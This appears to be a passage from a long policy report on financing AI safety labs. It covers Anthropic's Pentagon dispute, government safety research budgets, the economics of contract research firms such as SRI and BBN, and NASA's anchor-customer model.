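The disputed clause in The Intercept's documents, under which OpenAI would provide models with "minimal refusal rates", would have gone further. Outsiders can't confirm that the final contract omitted the clause unless they see the unredacted text. Even if it was only a draft, the clause suggests that someone involved wanted to use a contract to change the model itself.

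Some refusals should be removed. A military doctor, for example, can't use a model that won't discuss blast injuries. But a blanket target for fewer refusals would also apply to those a safety lab had trained on purpose, so its researchers would be working to remove their own safeguards.

### Estimated losses and actual growth

Anthropic's executives told the courts that, besides the immediate loss of $150 million in Defense Department business, the company feared losing 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. They said the damage to its 2026 revenue could be "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

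Anthropic's revenue grew quickly over the same months. The figures it disclosed for its share sale imply revenue of a little under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and between $11 billion and $12 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would be about 6% of the year's revenue, assuming the fourth quarter only matches the third.

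The growth does not prove the estimates wrong, because executives had assumed a full, lasting ban, and Lin blocked most of it after four weeks. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute, and it still says the designation has cost it billions. The company could absorb the loss, whatever its true size.

### Could a dependent lab have refused?

Anthropic did not know in February how fast it would grow, but at its first-quarter pace it was taking in nearly $19 billion a year. The $500 million it expected from all public-sector customers in 2026 was less than 3% of that, and the $150 million under immediate threat was less than 1%. Losing several billion dollars would have hurt the company but not closed it.

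By comparison, a 100-person safety lab that costs $50 million a year and gets all of it from the Pentagon would have perhaps six months of income left if it refused the same terms. Contracts with four other federal agencies would not have protected it either, because a lab in effect has one funder if one official can cancel all its contracts. Trump's order covered every agency on the same afternoon.

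Google and OpenAI had plenty of commercial income and signed, so that income was not enough to make a company refuse. Anthropic also believed in the two limits, and told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". To hold out, a lab needs money that the offended funder can't cut off, but that money doesn't have to come from products. A safety lab with a large endowment, or with several funders outside the US government, could have held out too.

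Product sales are not entirely safe by that standard. Hegseth tried to pressure Anthropic's private customers through his order to military contractors, and the courts, rather than the company's revenue, stopped most of that effort. A lab funded by donations would have had fewer customers for him to pressure.

Hegseth's January order applies to contracts for AI services. But a lab paid to study whether other companies' models deceive their users doesn't supply a model for the military to deploy, so the clause that caused this dispute might never come up. The Pentagon could still object to what such a lab published.

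A lab that can't afford to lose a government contract would probably give way quietly during negotiations rather than fight in public. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Public disputes like Anthropic's therefore come mostly from companies that could afford to refuse, and outsiders rarely learn when others give way.

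The government still has power over a lab that turns down its money. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by regulation, which it could do without being a customer. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel supply after negotiations had failed.

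## How much do governments spend on AI safety research?

A safety lab that doesn't want to depend on the Pentagon could apply to agencies that fund safety research for its own sake. Britain, the US, Canada and the EU together budget roughly $135 million a year for such research. More than half goes to two government institutes, and much of the rest to small teams. The total would cover the costs of a frontier lab without customers for less than two days, though it would fund researchers who study other companies' models for much longer.

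### The main programmes

Britain spends the most. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests frontier models and studies their risks. The department planned to give the institute £66 million in the year to March 2026 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that to $161 million, and the conversions below use the same rate of $1.34 to the pound.

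The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests commercial models. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists CAISI's funding as $11.0 million for fiscal 2026 and the request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. Some of the increase is for promoting American AI abroad, so counting all of it as safety research would overstate safety spending. Both the request and the House's draft budget would cut total funding for NIST's laboratories.

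The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pays for related work on making AI resistant to attack, but it has no separate budget category for AI safety. Leaving that work out could make the total too low by tens of millions of dollars.

In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in testing models for dangerous abilities.

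| Programme | Amount | Period | Recipient | Payment terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | April 2026 to March 2030 | The institute, which passes some on | Annual budget |
| Addition for the institute | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | The institute | Government budget |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5 million | Launched in 2025 | Outside researchers, up to £200,000 per project | Grants |
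| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | 60 outside projects, up to £1 million each | Monthly in arrears |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Outside teams | Negotiated milestones |
| CAISI (US) | $11 million | Fiscal 2026 | The center | Annual budget |
| NSF safe machine learning (US) | $20 million | Awards from 2023 | Mostly universities | Grants |
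| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The institute and outside researchers | Budget and grants |
| European Commission tender | About €9 million | About three years | Outside evaluators | Service contracts |

Adding up the rows could count some money twice. The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a research fund whose other backers include the Canadian institute and ARIA, the British agency that runs Safeguarded AI. Their contributions may already be in their own budgets. Companies and charities also pay into the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, so governments supplied at most £21.4 million of the fund's £27 million.

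NIST's budget is similarly easy to misread. The $55 million that House members (2026) cite for its AI research includes CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's wording, which sets a minimum ("no less than" $55 million) for AI research overall but a maximum ("up to" $10 million) for new work through CAISI, the part closest to safety.

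The Treasury's October package also included £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence. The table excludes this money because most of it pays for using AI against other threats, not for finding out whether AI itself is safe.

### Staff costs and outside research

A private lab can compete only for the money that governments spend outside their own institutes. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. At $500,000 each, the figure used earlier for a private lab, they would cost £37 million of the £60 million budget. That rate is probably too high for British public servants, but the budget must also cover managers and substantial computing.

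The institute buys some outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million scheme with grants of up to £200,000. The largest grant would employ one person for about six months at the same rate.

Governments buy at most about $80 million of outside research a year: $23 million through Safeguarded AI, $29 million through the Alignment Project, $7 million through the Challenge Fund, and about $20 million through the NSF, Canadian and European programmes. The true amount is probably well below that, because this total counts one-off rounds as if they recurred every year and Canada's whole budget as if it were spent outside its institute.

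### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The £15 million included money from Anthropic and several charities. Recipients could also get computing credits donated by Amazon.

Applicants first sent in a short proposal. The AI Security Institute then assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping the team write a full application. Of more than 800 applicants, 101 made the shortlist and 60 (about 7% of the total) won grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

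The average grant was about £450,000, enough to employ one researcher for a little over a year. One winner was LawZero, a non-profit lab founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing an AI system that judges how reliable information is and has as little ability as possible to pursue its own goals. A safety lab like LawZero might hope to operate without selling products, but the largest grant in the round, £1 million, would employ fewer than three of its researchers for a year.

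The payment terms are a bigger problem for such a lab than the size of the grants. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. It may make one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The lab needs working capital, which is cash to cover its bills until the funder pays. A £1 million project that lasts a year costs about £83,000 a month. If the institute takes a month to check each report and pay, the lab has spent two months' costs, about £167,000, before it receives anything. A university can cover that from its other income, but a new lab has to find a donor or a lender. To cover the same two months, a 100-person lab would need about $8 million and a frontier lab $5 billion.

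Applying also takes time. The first deadline was September 10, 2025, and the guidance promised decisions by mid-November. The government announced the winners on February 20, 2026, though it may have told them earlier. A team that had hired people in anticipation of funding might have had to pay them for months without it.

In February the AI Security Institute promised to open applications for a second round of grants in the summer, but a later notice on its *The Alignment Project* page says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants, which may suit a professor whose university pays their salary, but a lab that hired staff for the first round may have nothing to apply for when its money runs out.

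A lab in this position can't safely rent computers for three years either, because its grant may end after one. It has to rent for short periods, which costs more. Donated computing credits help only as long as the donor provides them.

### The £18 million award that nobody received

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned something much closer to what a new lab needs. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea of a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's plans before anyone relied on them. Experts, helped by AI, would write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid and define which outcomes were unsafe. A powerful AI, kept isolated, would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the plan avoided those outcomes. A simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

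ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £18 million to a single British non-profit to adapt frontier models to this work in 2026 and 2027. ARIA excluded companies and universities because it doubted they could meet its standards for governance and security, although they could set up a separate non-profit. It set aside another £1 million to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared their bids.

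The winner also had to secure pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. That minimum would have given the lab £21.6 million over two years, or about $14.5 million a year, enough for 29 people. ARIA would have supplied 83% of the money. It recognised the risk of the lab depending on it and asked applicants how they would become independent.

ARIA funded nobody, as it had warned it might. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected. Many of the abilities that the new lab was supposed to develop would soon come "online" anyway, he wrote, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, the agency's leaders quickly agreed.

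This was probably a sensible use of public money. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, who could point to Claude rebuilding a 16,000-line piece of software by itself. But Dalrymple's reasons mainly concerned the technical half of the plan. ARIA had also wanted an organisation that would set a new standard for governing dangerous technology, and better models do not provide that. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that another reason for changing course was that governments had become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

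The £18 million went to the programme's software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. It kept its contracts with the teams already building tools and let existing application projects run to their scheduled end. Teams preparing bids for the £18 million had no signed agreements to protect them.

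The money still on offer suits small, specialised teams. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, to be built in eight-week cycles. It reviews applications every quarter and may make no awards in a given round. The programme ends in late 2027. Universities host most of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists as funded under the programme. They can keep their researchers employed when a programme changes direction, which would have been harder for a lab founded to win the £18 million.

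### The total against the cost of a lab

The AI Security Institute's basic budget is about $80 million a year. Safeguarded AI adds $23 million if ARIA spends its £59 million evenly over three and a half years, and CAISI adds $11 million. The NSF, Canadian and European programmes add at most about $20 million, for a total of about $135 million a year. The Alignment Project may also include government money from outside these budgets, but that would add less than $30 million, and only for one round.

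The total should grow. If the British institute spends its extra £120 million over the three years from April 2027, that will add $54 million a year. Congress could add $17 million by granting CAISI's full request. Together, these increases would bring the total to about $205 million. CAISI's future is less secure than the British institute's because no law yet establishes CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026. The bill would also authorise funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

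| Kind of lab | Cost per year | What $135 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people studying other companies' models | $50 million | Nearly three labs |
| Training models below the frontier | $250–510 million | About three to six months |
| Frontier research without customers | $30 billion | 1.6 days |

Only the first kind of work is within reach, and the table makes even that look more achievable than it is, because most of the money stays inside government. If one lab won all of the about $80 million that might go to outsiders, it could employ about 160 people. In practice, dozens of teams share the money.

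Anthropic uses roughly $1.6 billion of computing a year for its own safety work, about 12 times what all these governments spend on safety research, including salaries.

Industry has given outside researchers much less. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced with several charities in October 2023, began with a little over $10 million, less than a third the size of the Alignment Project. Anthropic alone now spends about $69 billion a year.

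### Could researchers use more money?

The usual economic argument for public funding is that a company can't capture the full value of safety research. If it finds a reliable way to detect deception in models, its competitors can copy the method once it publishes, and the public benefits without paying. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government announcement *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Irving's institute spends public money on this research, but many researchers with less at stake agree. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority.

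That survey did not ask whether governments should pay, or for what. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists the narrower question of how important and tractable 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security were. All but one rated at least one area as both important and tractable. That standard is easy to meet, but the ratings could help an agency choose among topics.

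Politicians often want the same budgets to serve other goals, such as national competitiveness. The House members who asked for more money for NIST argued that its work on AI was vital to "maintaining the United States' edge". A lab funded for that reason may have trouble defending a finding that American companies should slow down.

ARIA's reversal is the best argument against simply spending more. If companies will soon develop a capability for their own reasons, a public grant to develop it adds little. Public money is better spent on work that companies have no reason to do or to publish, such as independent checks of their safety claims.

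The Alignment Project's applications suggest that researchers could use somewhat more funding. The institute turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. Some were presumably weak, but all had passed a first review. The other 700 proposals are weaker evidence, since anyone can send in a short proposal. Even if all 800 had deserved the average grant, funding them would have cost £360 million, about six days of spending on frontier research.

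All of these were proposals for projects, many of them from people who already had university posts, so they provide little evidence about whether a new organisation could hire a hundred good researchers at once. Senior people are so scarce that Bengio founded one of the Alignment Project's grantees, sat on the fund's advisory board and was Safeguarded AI's scientific director. ARIA's £18 million award would have tested whether a government could start a safety lab from nothing, but the agency cancelled it.

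## How have research firms lived on government contracts?

Private research firms in the US have lived on government contracts since the 1940s. BBN built the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. SRI International invented the computer mouse and developed the technology behind Apple's Siri. Both firms earned most of their income from research that clients commissioned. Contracts let them keep their skilled staff together for decades, but left little money for large machines or for research they chose themselves.

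### How contract research works

A firm usually begins by writing a proposal, at its own expense, in response to an agency's description of a problem. If it wins, it does the work, reports on it and sends invoices. SRI International's audited accounts for 2024, *Reports on Consolidated Financial Statements and Federal Award Programs*, list agreements including grants, fixed-price contracts and cost-plus contracts.

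Under a cost-plus contract, the firm first charges its direct costs, such as the hours that researchers spend on the project. It then adds a share of its overhead, which includes rent, managers, accountants and the time spent on failed proposals. These costs don't come from any single project, so the firm and the government agree on a rate for charging them. At a rate of 100%, the firm adds a dollar of overhead to each dollar of direct cost. Finally, it adds a fee, the only part that doesn't repay money the firm has already spent.

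Overhead rates can change after the work is finished. When SRI's accounts appeared in June 2025, government auditors had settled its rates only up to 2020, so they could still reduce what it had earned on four years of work. SRI also has to wait for its money. At the end of 2024 it had done $58.0 million of work that it had not yet invoiced, and customers owed it another $29.9 million on invoices. Together that is about 80 days of project revenue, although advances from customers offset $24.8 million of it.

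### Where $1 million goes

Suppose an agency pays $1 million for a project whose only direct cost is salaries. In 2024 SRI had $1.23 of indirect costs for every dollar of direct costs, which can serve as a rough overhead rate. If the fee is 7% of costs, an assumption for this example, the money divides as follows:

| Part of the price | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $420,000 | Researchers' time on the project |
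| Overhead | $515,000 | Offices, managers, accounting, proposals |
| Fee | $65,000 | Costs the government won't repay, then whatever the firm chooses |

Even if the firm saved the whole fee, it would need 15 of these projects to put aside $1 million for equipment.

A research firm could buy equipment for a project and bill the agency, but the equipment would then usually belong to the government. SRI International leaves such purchases off its balance sheet for that reason. The firm could also buy its own machines, but it would need the money up front and would recover it only gradually through overhead. A lab that bought $1 billion of AI chips and spread the cost over five years, for example, could charge $200 million a year, as long as it kept winning enough contracts.

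SRI has little room to borrow for purchases like that. In 2024 it spent $17.0 million on buildings and equipment, exceeding the $12 million limit it had agreed with its bank, though the bank waived the breach. At $30 billion a year, a frontier lab without customers would spend $17 million in about five hours.

In practice SRI kept much less than 7%. In 2024 its surplus from operations was $2.5 million on revenue of $437.6 million, after a loss of $21.0 million the year before. Project revenue didn't cover its total costs, and royalties on its inventions, which rose from $4.5 million to $32.8 million, made up most of the difference. A safety lab that wanted every developer to adopt its methods would probably give them away, so it couldn't count on royalties.

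SRI spent only $7.6 million, or 1.7% of revenue, on its own research programmes. That would employ about 15 people at the $500,000 per person per year used earlier for a safety lab. Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, also pays for some of its own projects and had 249 under way in 2025. But it promotes the programme partly as a way to find new clients, which suggests that future customers influence even the research it pays for itself.

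### BBN

Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) began in 1948 as a partnership of acoustics consultants in Massachusetts. In the late 1960s it won the contract to build the ARPANET for ARPA, as DARPA was then called. BBN put a modified minicomputer at each site to pass data between that site's main computer and the rest of the network. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, counts four sites in 1970 and 23 a year later.

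Robert Kahn, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN, joined DARPA in 1972. He and the computer scientist Vinton Cerf then developed the rules that computers still use to exchange data over the internet. Kahn later ran the DARPA office that paid for much of the country's AI research. Contract firms could therefore have some influence over their customers, because their staff sometimes moved to the funding agencies and chose the next projects.

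BBN's speech research was less secure. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a system that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. BBN and SRI took part. According to the National Research Council, a system from Carnegie Mellon University came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, and some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. DARPA ended the programme and did not fund a planned second five-year phase.

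When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. That would be harder for a safety lab, because researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, whereas a vocabulary of 1,000 words is easy to count. A lab could do good work and still lose its contract because the sponsor expected a different kind of proof.

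GTE, a telephone company, bought BBN in 1997, and the defence contractor Raytheon bought it in 2009. BBN still does research as part of Raytheon's parent company, RTX. RTX doesn't publish separate accounts for BBN, so its current size and the government's share of its income are unclear. A non-profit is harder to buy, which is one reason for a safety lab to copy SRI's legal form rather than BBN's.

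### SRI International

Stanford University's trustees founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946. During the Vietnam War, students protested against the institute's military research, and in 1970 it separated from the university. SRI agreed to pay Stanford a share of its revenue. Under terms revised in 2023, it owes 0.4% of most of its revenue each year from 2025 and can stop after ten payments.

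Some of SRI's best-known work came from contracts that gave researchers a lot of freedom. Douglas Engelbart used money from ARPA and NASA to study how computers could help people think and work. In 1968 his group demonstrated an office system with a mouse and windows. Researchers at Xerox built on it, and Apple and Microsoft later sold products based on these ideas to the public.

SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 1966, used DARPA money to build Shakey, the first mobile robot that could reason about its own actions. Earlier robots needed an instruction for every movement, but Shakey could break a task into steps by itself. Its planning software influenced AI research long after SRI stopped using the robot. Decades later, DARPA paid SRI to lead CALO, a project to build an office assistant that learned from its user. SRI used the technology to start a company called Siri in 2008,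 and Apple bought it two years later.

The government is still SRI's main customer. In 2024 SRI spent $287.0 million under federal awards, equal to about 71% of its project revenue. Some of that went to partner organisations, but the figure also excludes "other transaction" agreements like those the Pentagon signed with frontier developers. SRI still does AI research for DARPA and other agencies. Its accounts identify most awards only by number, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is for AI.

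### When the sponsor changed its mind

In the 1960s DARPA's computing office gave its AI researchers broad goals and rarely asked for work with immediate uses. That began to change in 1969, when the office created a formal AI programme with its own budget line. Managers then had to justify the spending to the Pentagon and Congress, and they asked researchers for more reports and more tangible results.

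In the same year, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research not directly related to a specific military function. The rule didn't last long, and some DARPA managers thought they could satisfy it by rewriting project descriptions. The National Research Council concludes that this often worked, but that the amendment and the political mood behind it made government funders less patient for years. Defence funding for mathematics and computer science fell to a two-decade low in 1975.

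In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical review of AI research that was especially harsh about robotics. Britain ended support for AI research at most of its universities. In the US, the review prompted a study of DARPA's own programme, and the agency moved money from robotics to research with a clear military purpose. This hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robotics and made real advances with its robot Shakey.

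Researchers call periods like this AI winters, but the American one was milder than the name suggests. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that Lighthill's report had no effect in the US. The promises researchers had to make changed more than the amount of funding, and SRI's robotics group was badly placed to make the new ones.

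DARPA's next big AI programme, Strategic Computing, was supposed to spend $1 billion over ten years from 1983. It paid for applied projects such as a self-driving army vehicle, and most of its main AI and software contractors were established defence firms. Several projects had trouble meeting their milestones. The National Research Council's figures show what happened to federal AI funding, in millions of dollars:

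| Funding | 1984 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic AI research | 21.6 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Agencies outside defence, basic AI research | 12.0 | 26.5 | 35.0 |
| All federal AI research, basic and applied | 105.6 | 257.0 | 274.0 |

DARPA cut its basic AI research by 18% in a single year while total federal AI funding rose by 7%. Civilian agencies added slightly more to basic research than DARPA cut. A lab that already worked for several agencies might have replaced the lost money, but one that relied on DARPA would have had to lay people off or switch to applied work. The table ends in 1988. Between 1991 and 1996, the DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year.

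### RAND, MITRE and long-term sponsorship

The US government funds research it expects to need for decades through a more stable arrangement, the federally funded research and development center, which a private organisation runs for a sponsoring agency. RAND began this way in 1946, as an Air Force project to study intercontinental warfare. Its Air Force money also paid for much of the Logic Theorist, which many regard as the first successful AI program. MITRE, a non-profit that grew out of Cold War air defence, runs several centers today.

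The sponsor signs a contract for up to five years and can renew it repeatedly. One center, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has worked under the same contract since 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). Federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to the contractor's staff, so a center can compete for scarce specialists more easily than a ministry. Centers may also see sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary information.

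In return, the center gives up most of its freedom to look for other work. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2023) says that a center gets special access, but must avoid conflicts of interest and may compete only for the right to run a center. The restriction doesn't cover the parent organisation, so RAND or MITRE can raise money elsewhere.

This would suit a lab that tests other companies' models. A developer might be more willing to show an unreleased model to a center that is barred from competing with it. The parent organisation could also keep a separate, donor-funded group for research that the sponsor didn't want. But the center would still depend on one agency. At the Defense Department's centers, the main sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract, and Congress limits the total staff time the department can use. A center in that position could hardly resist its sponsor as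 Anthropic did.

A new center would also need a willing agency. Gallo notes that every year since 1993 Congress has forbidden the Defense Department to create more centers. The ban doesn't apply to civilian agencies. NIST, which includes the government's AI testing center, CAISI, already sponsors one, so a second for AI safety is at least conceivable. Companies that sell technical services would probably object, because they have long complained that the centers do work that private firms could do as well.

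Long sponsorship hasn't protected basic research at the centers either. Its share of their federally funded work fell from 38% in 2007 to 21% in 2024, while the share for applied research rose from 25% to 40%.

### How much freedom could a lab buy?

The main weakness of contract research for a safety lab is that the lab would have to do so much of it to pay for its own ideas. A 100-person safety lab costs $50 million a year. To spend that much on research of its own choosing, a lab earning the 7% fee in the example would need about $770 million of contracts a year, nearly twice SRI's project revenue. If it spent the same share of revenue on its own research as SRI does, it would need almost $2.9 billion of revenue.

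The model works much better when the customer already wants the research the lab was founded to do. Engelbart and the Shakey team didn't have to save up fees to fund ambitious work, because their sponsors paid for it directly. But they owed that freedom to a few sympathetic officials, and later officials took some of it away. A safety lab could reduce the risk of losing such freedom by working for several agencies, ideally in more than one country, and by agreeing with each in advance how it would judge the results.

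Sympathetic officials could also afford the best equipment of the day. DARPA's computing office had a budget of $23 million in 1970, and over the next few years it paid for both the ARPANET and an experimental supercomputer. DARPA's entire 2026 budget is about $4.3 billion, which would cover the costs of a frontier lab with no customer revenue for less than two months. All 41 federally funded centers, including nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, together did about $31 billion of federally funded research in 2024, roughly the cost of running that one lab for a year.

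## Could a government anchor customer finance a frontier lab?

Research contracts repay a lab for its work as it goes along. A government can also act as an anchor customer, a buyer whose early, large and reliable orders for a service that doesn't exist yet help the supplier raise the money to build it. NASA became one for SpaceX in 2008, when it ordered $1.6 billion of cargo flights three months after the company's first successful launch. A frontier lab with no other customers would need orders of about $37 billion a year. The US government could afford that, but it would have little reason to pay so much while rival developers sell to everyone.

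### How an order becomes finance

Suppose a government orders five years of AI model testing from a lab at $100 million a year, and the work costs the lab $60 million a year. The lab has $40 million a year left to repay a loan. At 8% interest, a lender who trusted the order completely could lend about $160 million, and the lab could buy its computers up front. A lender who thought there was a 20% chance each year that the government would cancel would lend only about $89 million.

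The government therefore needs a multi-year budget that lenders find credible. It must also specify the service precisely and have a way to check delivery. Its order has to make up a large share of early demand, or the supplier will design the product for other customers.

### NASA's cargo programme

In 2005 NASA was preparing to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. It set aside $500 million to help companies develop their own rockets and capsules. In August 2006 it promised $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's history of the programme (Hackler and Wright, 2014). NASA made both awards through its own version of the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon later signed with AI developers.

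Each company earned a fixed sum for each milestone, such as a design review, an engine test or a flight. Milestones came about once a quarter. NASA paid only after verifying the result, but then did so within three days. Some early milestones required the company to prove it had raised its own share of the cost, so NASA could withdraw before it had spent much.

SpaceX finished in 2012, about two and a half years late. NASA had paid $396 million, including $118 million that it added in 2011 for extra tests and other work to reduce risk. SpaceX had put in about $454 million, or 53% of the total.

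NASA ordered the cargo deliveries under a separate contract in December 2008, 18 months before SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew. SpaceX was to carry 20 tonnes over 12 flights for a fixed price of $1.6 billion. Bill Gerstenmaier, the official who chose the suppliers, would have preferred to see a demonstration first, but the shuttle's retirement left him no time. Musk wrote in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* that SpaceX would cover any overrun. He put the company's total spending from 2002 through its 2010 fiscal year at less than $800 million, half the value of this contract.

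### The partner that failed

Rocketplane Kistler met its first two technical milestones on schedule but could not raise its share of the money. It needed $500 million by May 2007 and had found $300 million by July. NASA ended the agreement that October, having paid $32.1 million, and later gave the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences, which already had enough cash to finish its rocket.

Rocketplane Kistler mainly blamed NASA for not guaranteeing a delivery contract. Investors could not be sure anyone would buy the flights, and in the summer of 2007 NASA indicated that it might order only three. Fourteen months after dropping the company, NASA ordered 20 flights from SpaceX and Orbital for a total of $3.5 billion.

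The complaint is plausible, but the company had other problems. The mortgage crisis was frightening investors, and Kistler Aerospace, which had designed the rocket, had gone bankrupt in 2003 owing more than $600 million. In 1997 Kistler had won an order worth over $100 million from a satellite maker, on condition that it could finance and build the rocket, which it never did. Investors have to trust the supplier as well as the buyer. SpaceX got through the same period without a delivery contract because Elon Musk had his own fortune and wealthy contacts.

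### What NASA saved

Hackler and Wright say that Falcon 9 cost about $400 million, as little as a tenth of what NASA's cost model had predicted. That comparison uses the model's highest estimate, $3,977 million for a traditional NASA programme. The estimate was based on poor information about the rocket.

NASA corrected the inputs to its cost estimates after its staff visited SpaceX. *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (NASA, 2011) gives revised figures of $1,383 million under a cost-plus contract and $443 million at a fixed price. The fixed-price figure is fairly close to what SpaceX spent up to the first launch, which the company put at just over $300 million in a statement carried by SpaceNews. But that figure leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises, which make up $483 million of the cost-plus estimate. Excluding these items from both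 estimates leaves $900 million against $443 million, so the fixed-price approach roughly halved the estimated cost.

In NASA's model, the biggest reasons for the difference were less government oversight and more stable requirements. An AI lab can't expect a similar saving, because the estimate of $30 billion a year for frontier research already comes from the accounts of private companies that work without NASA-style oversight.

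### Early integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government funding, though it knew the military wanted smaller electronics. Private buyers were sceptical, and IBM decided against integrated circuits for its new line of computers. NASA then chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) gives the sales that followed, though the government figures for the first three years are estimates.

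| Year | Government share of US sales | Sold to government ($ million) | Sold to other customers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

High early prices gave companies a reason to start making integrated circuits, and they learned to make them more cheaply by filling large orders. Many components had cost more than $100, but by late 1965 industrial buyers could get a simple circuit for a dollar, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). Robert Noyce, who ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, a leading manufacturer, thought the orders also drew in private research money. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had grown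 into about $100 million of research and development, though he couldn't know how much of that companies would have spent anyway.

### Why frontier AI is different

Frontier developers already have millions of private customers, whereas circuit makers had none in 1962. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and public-sector customers account for only about 1% of its sales. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion that quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Governments would have to buy $40 billion of that a year to match even the 37% share of the integrated circuit market that the US government had in 1968.

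Investors don't need a government order to believe a market exists. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public. But a lab that turned away private customers would have only the government's order to show investors.

Rising costs are another problem. SpaceX could fly much the same rocket 12 times, whereas a frontier lab has to keep building more expensive models. Suppose a lab accepted a fixed $150 billion for five years of work, based on costs of $30 billion a year. If its costs then rose by 50% a year, the money would run out about a month into the fourth year. The government could agree to cover the increases, but that would amount to a cost-plus contract.

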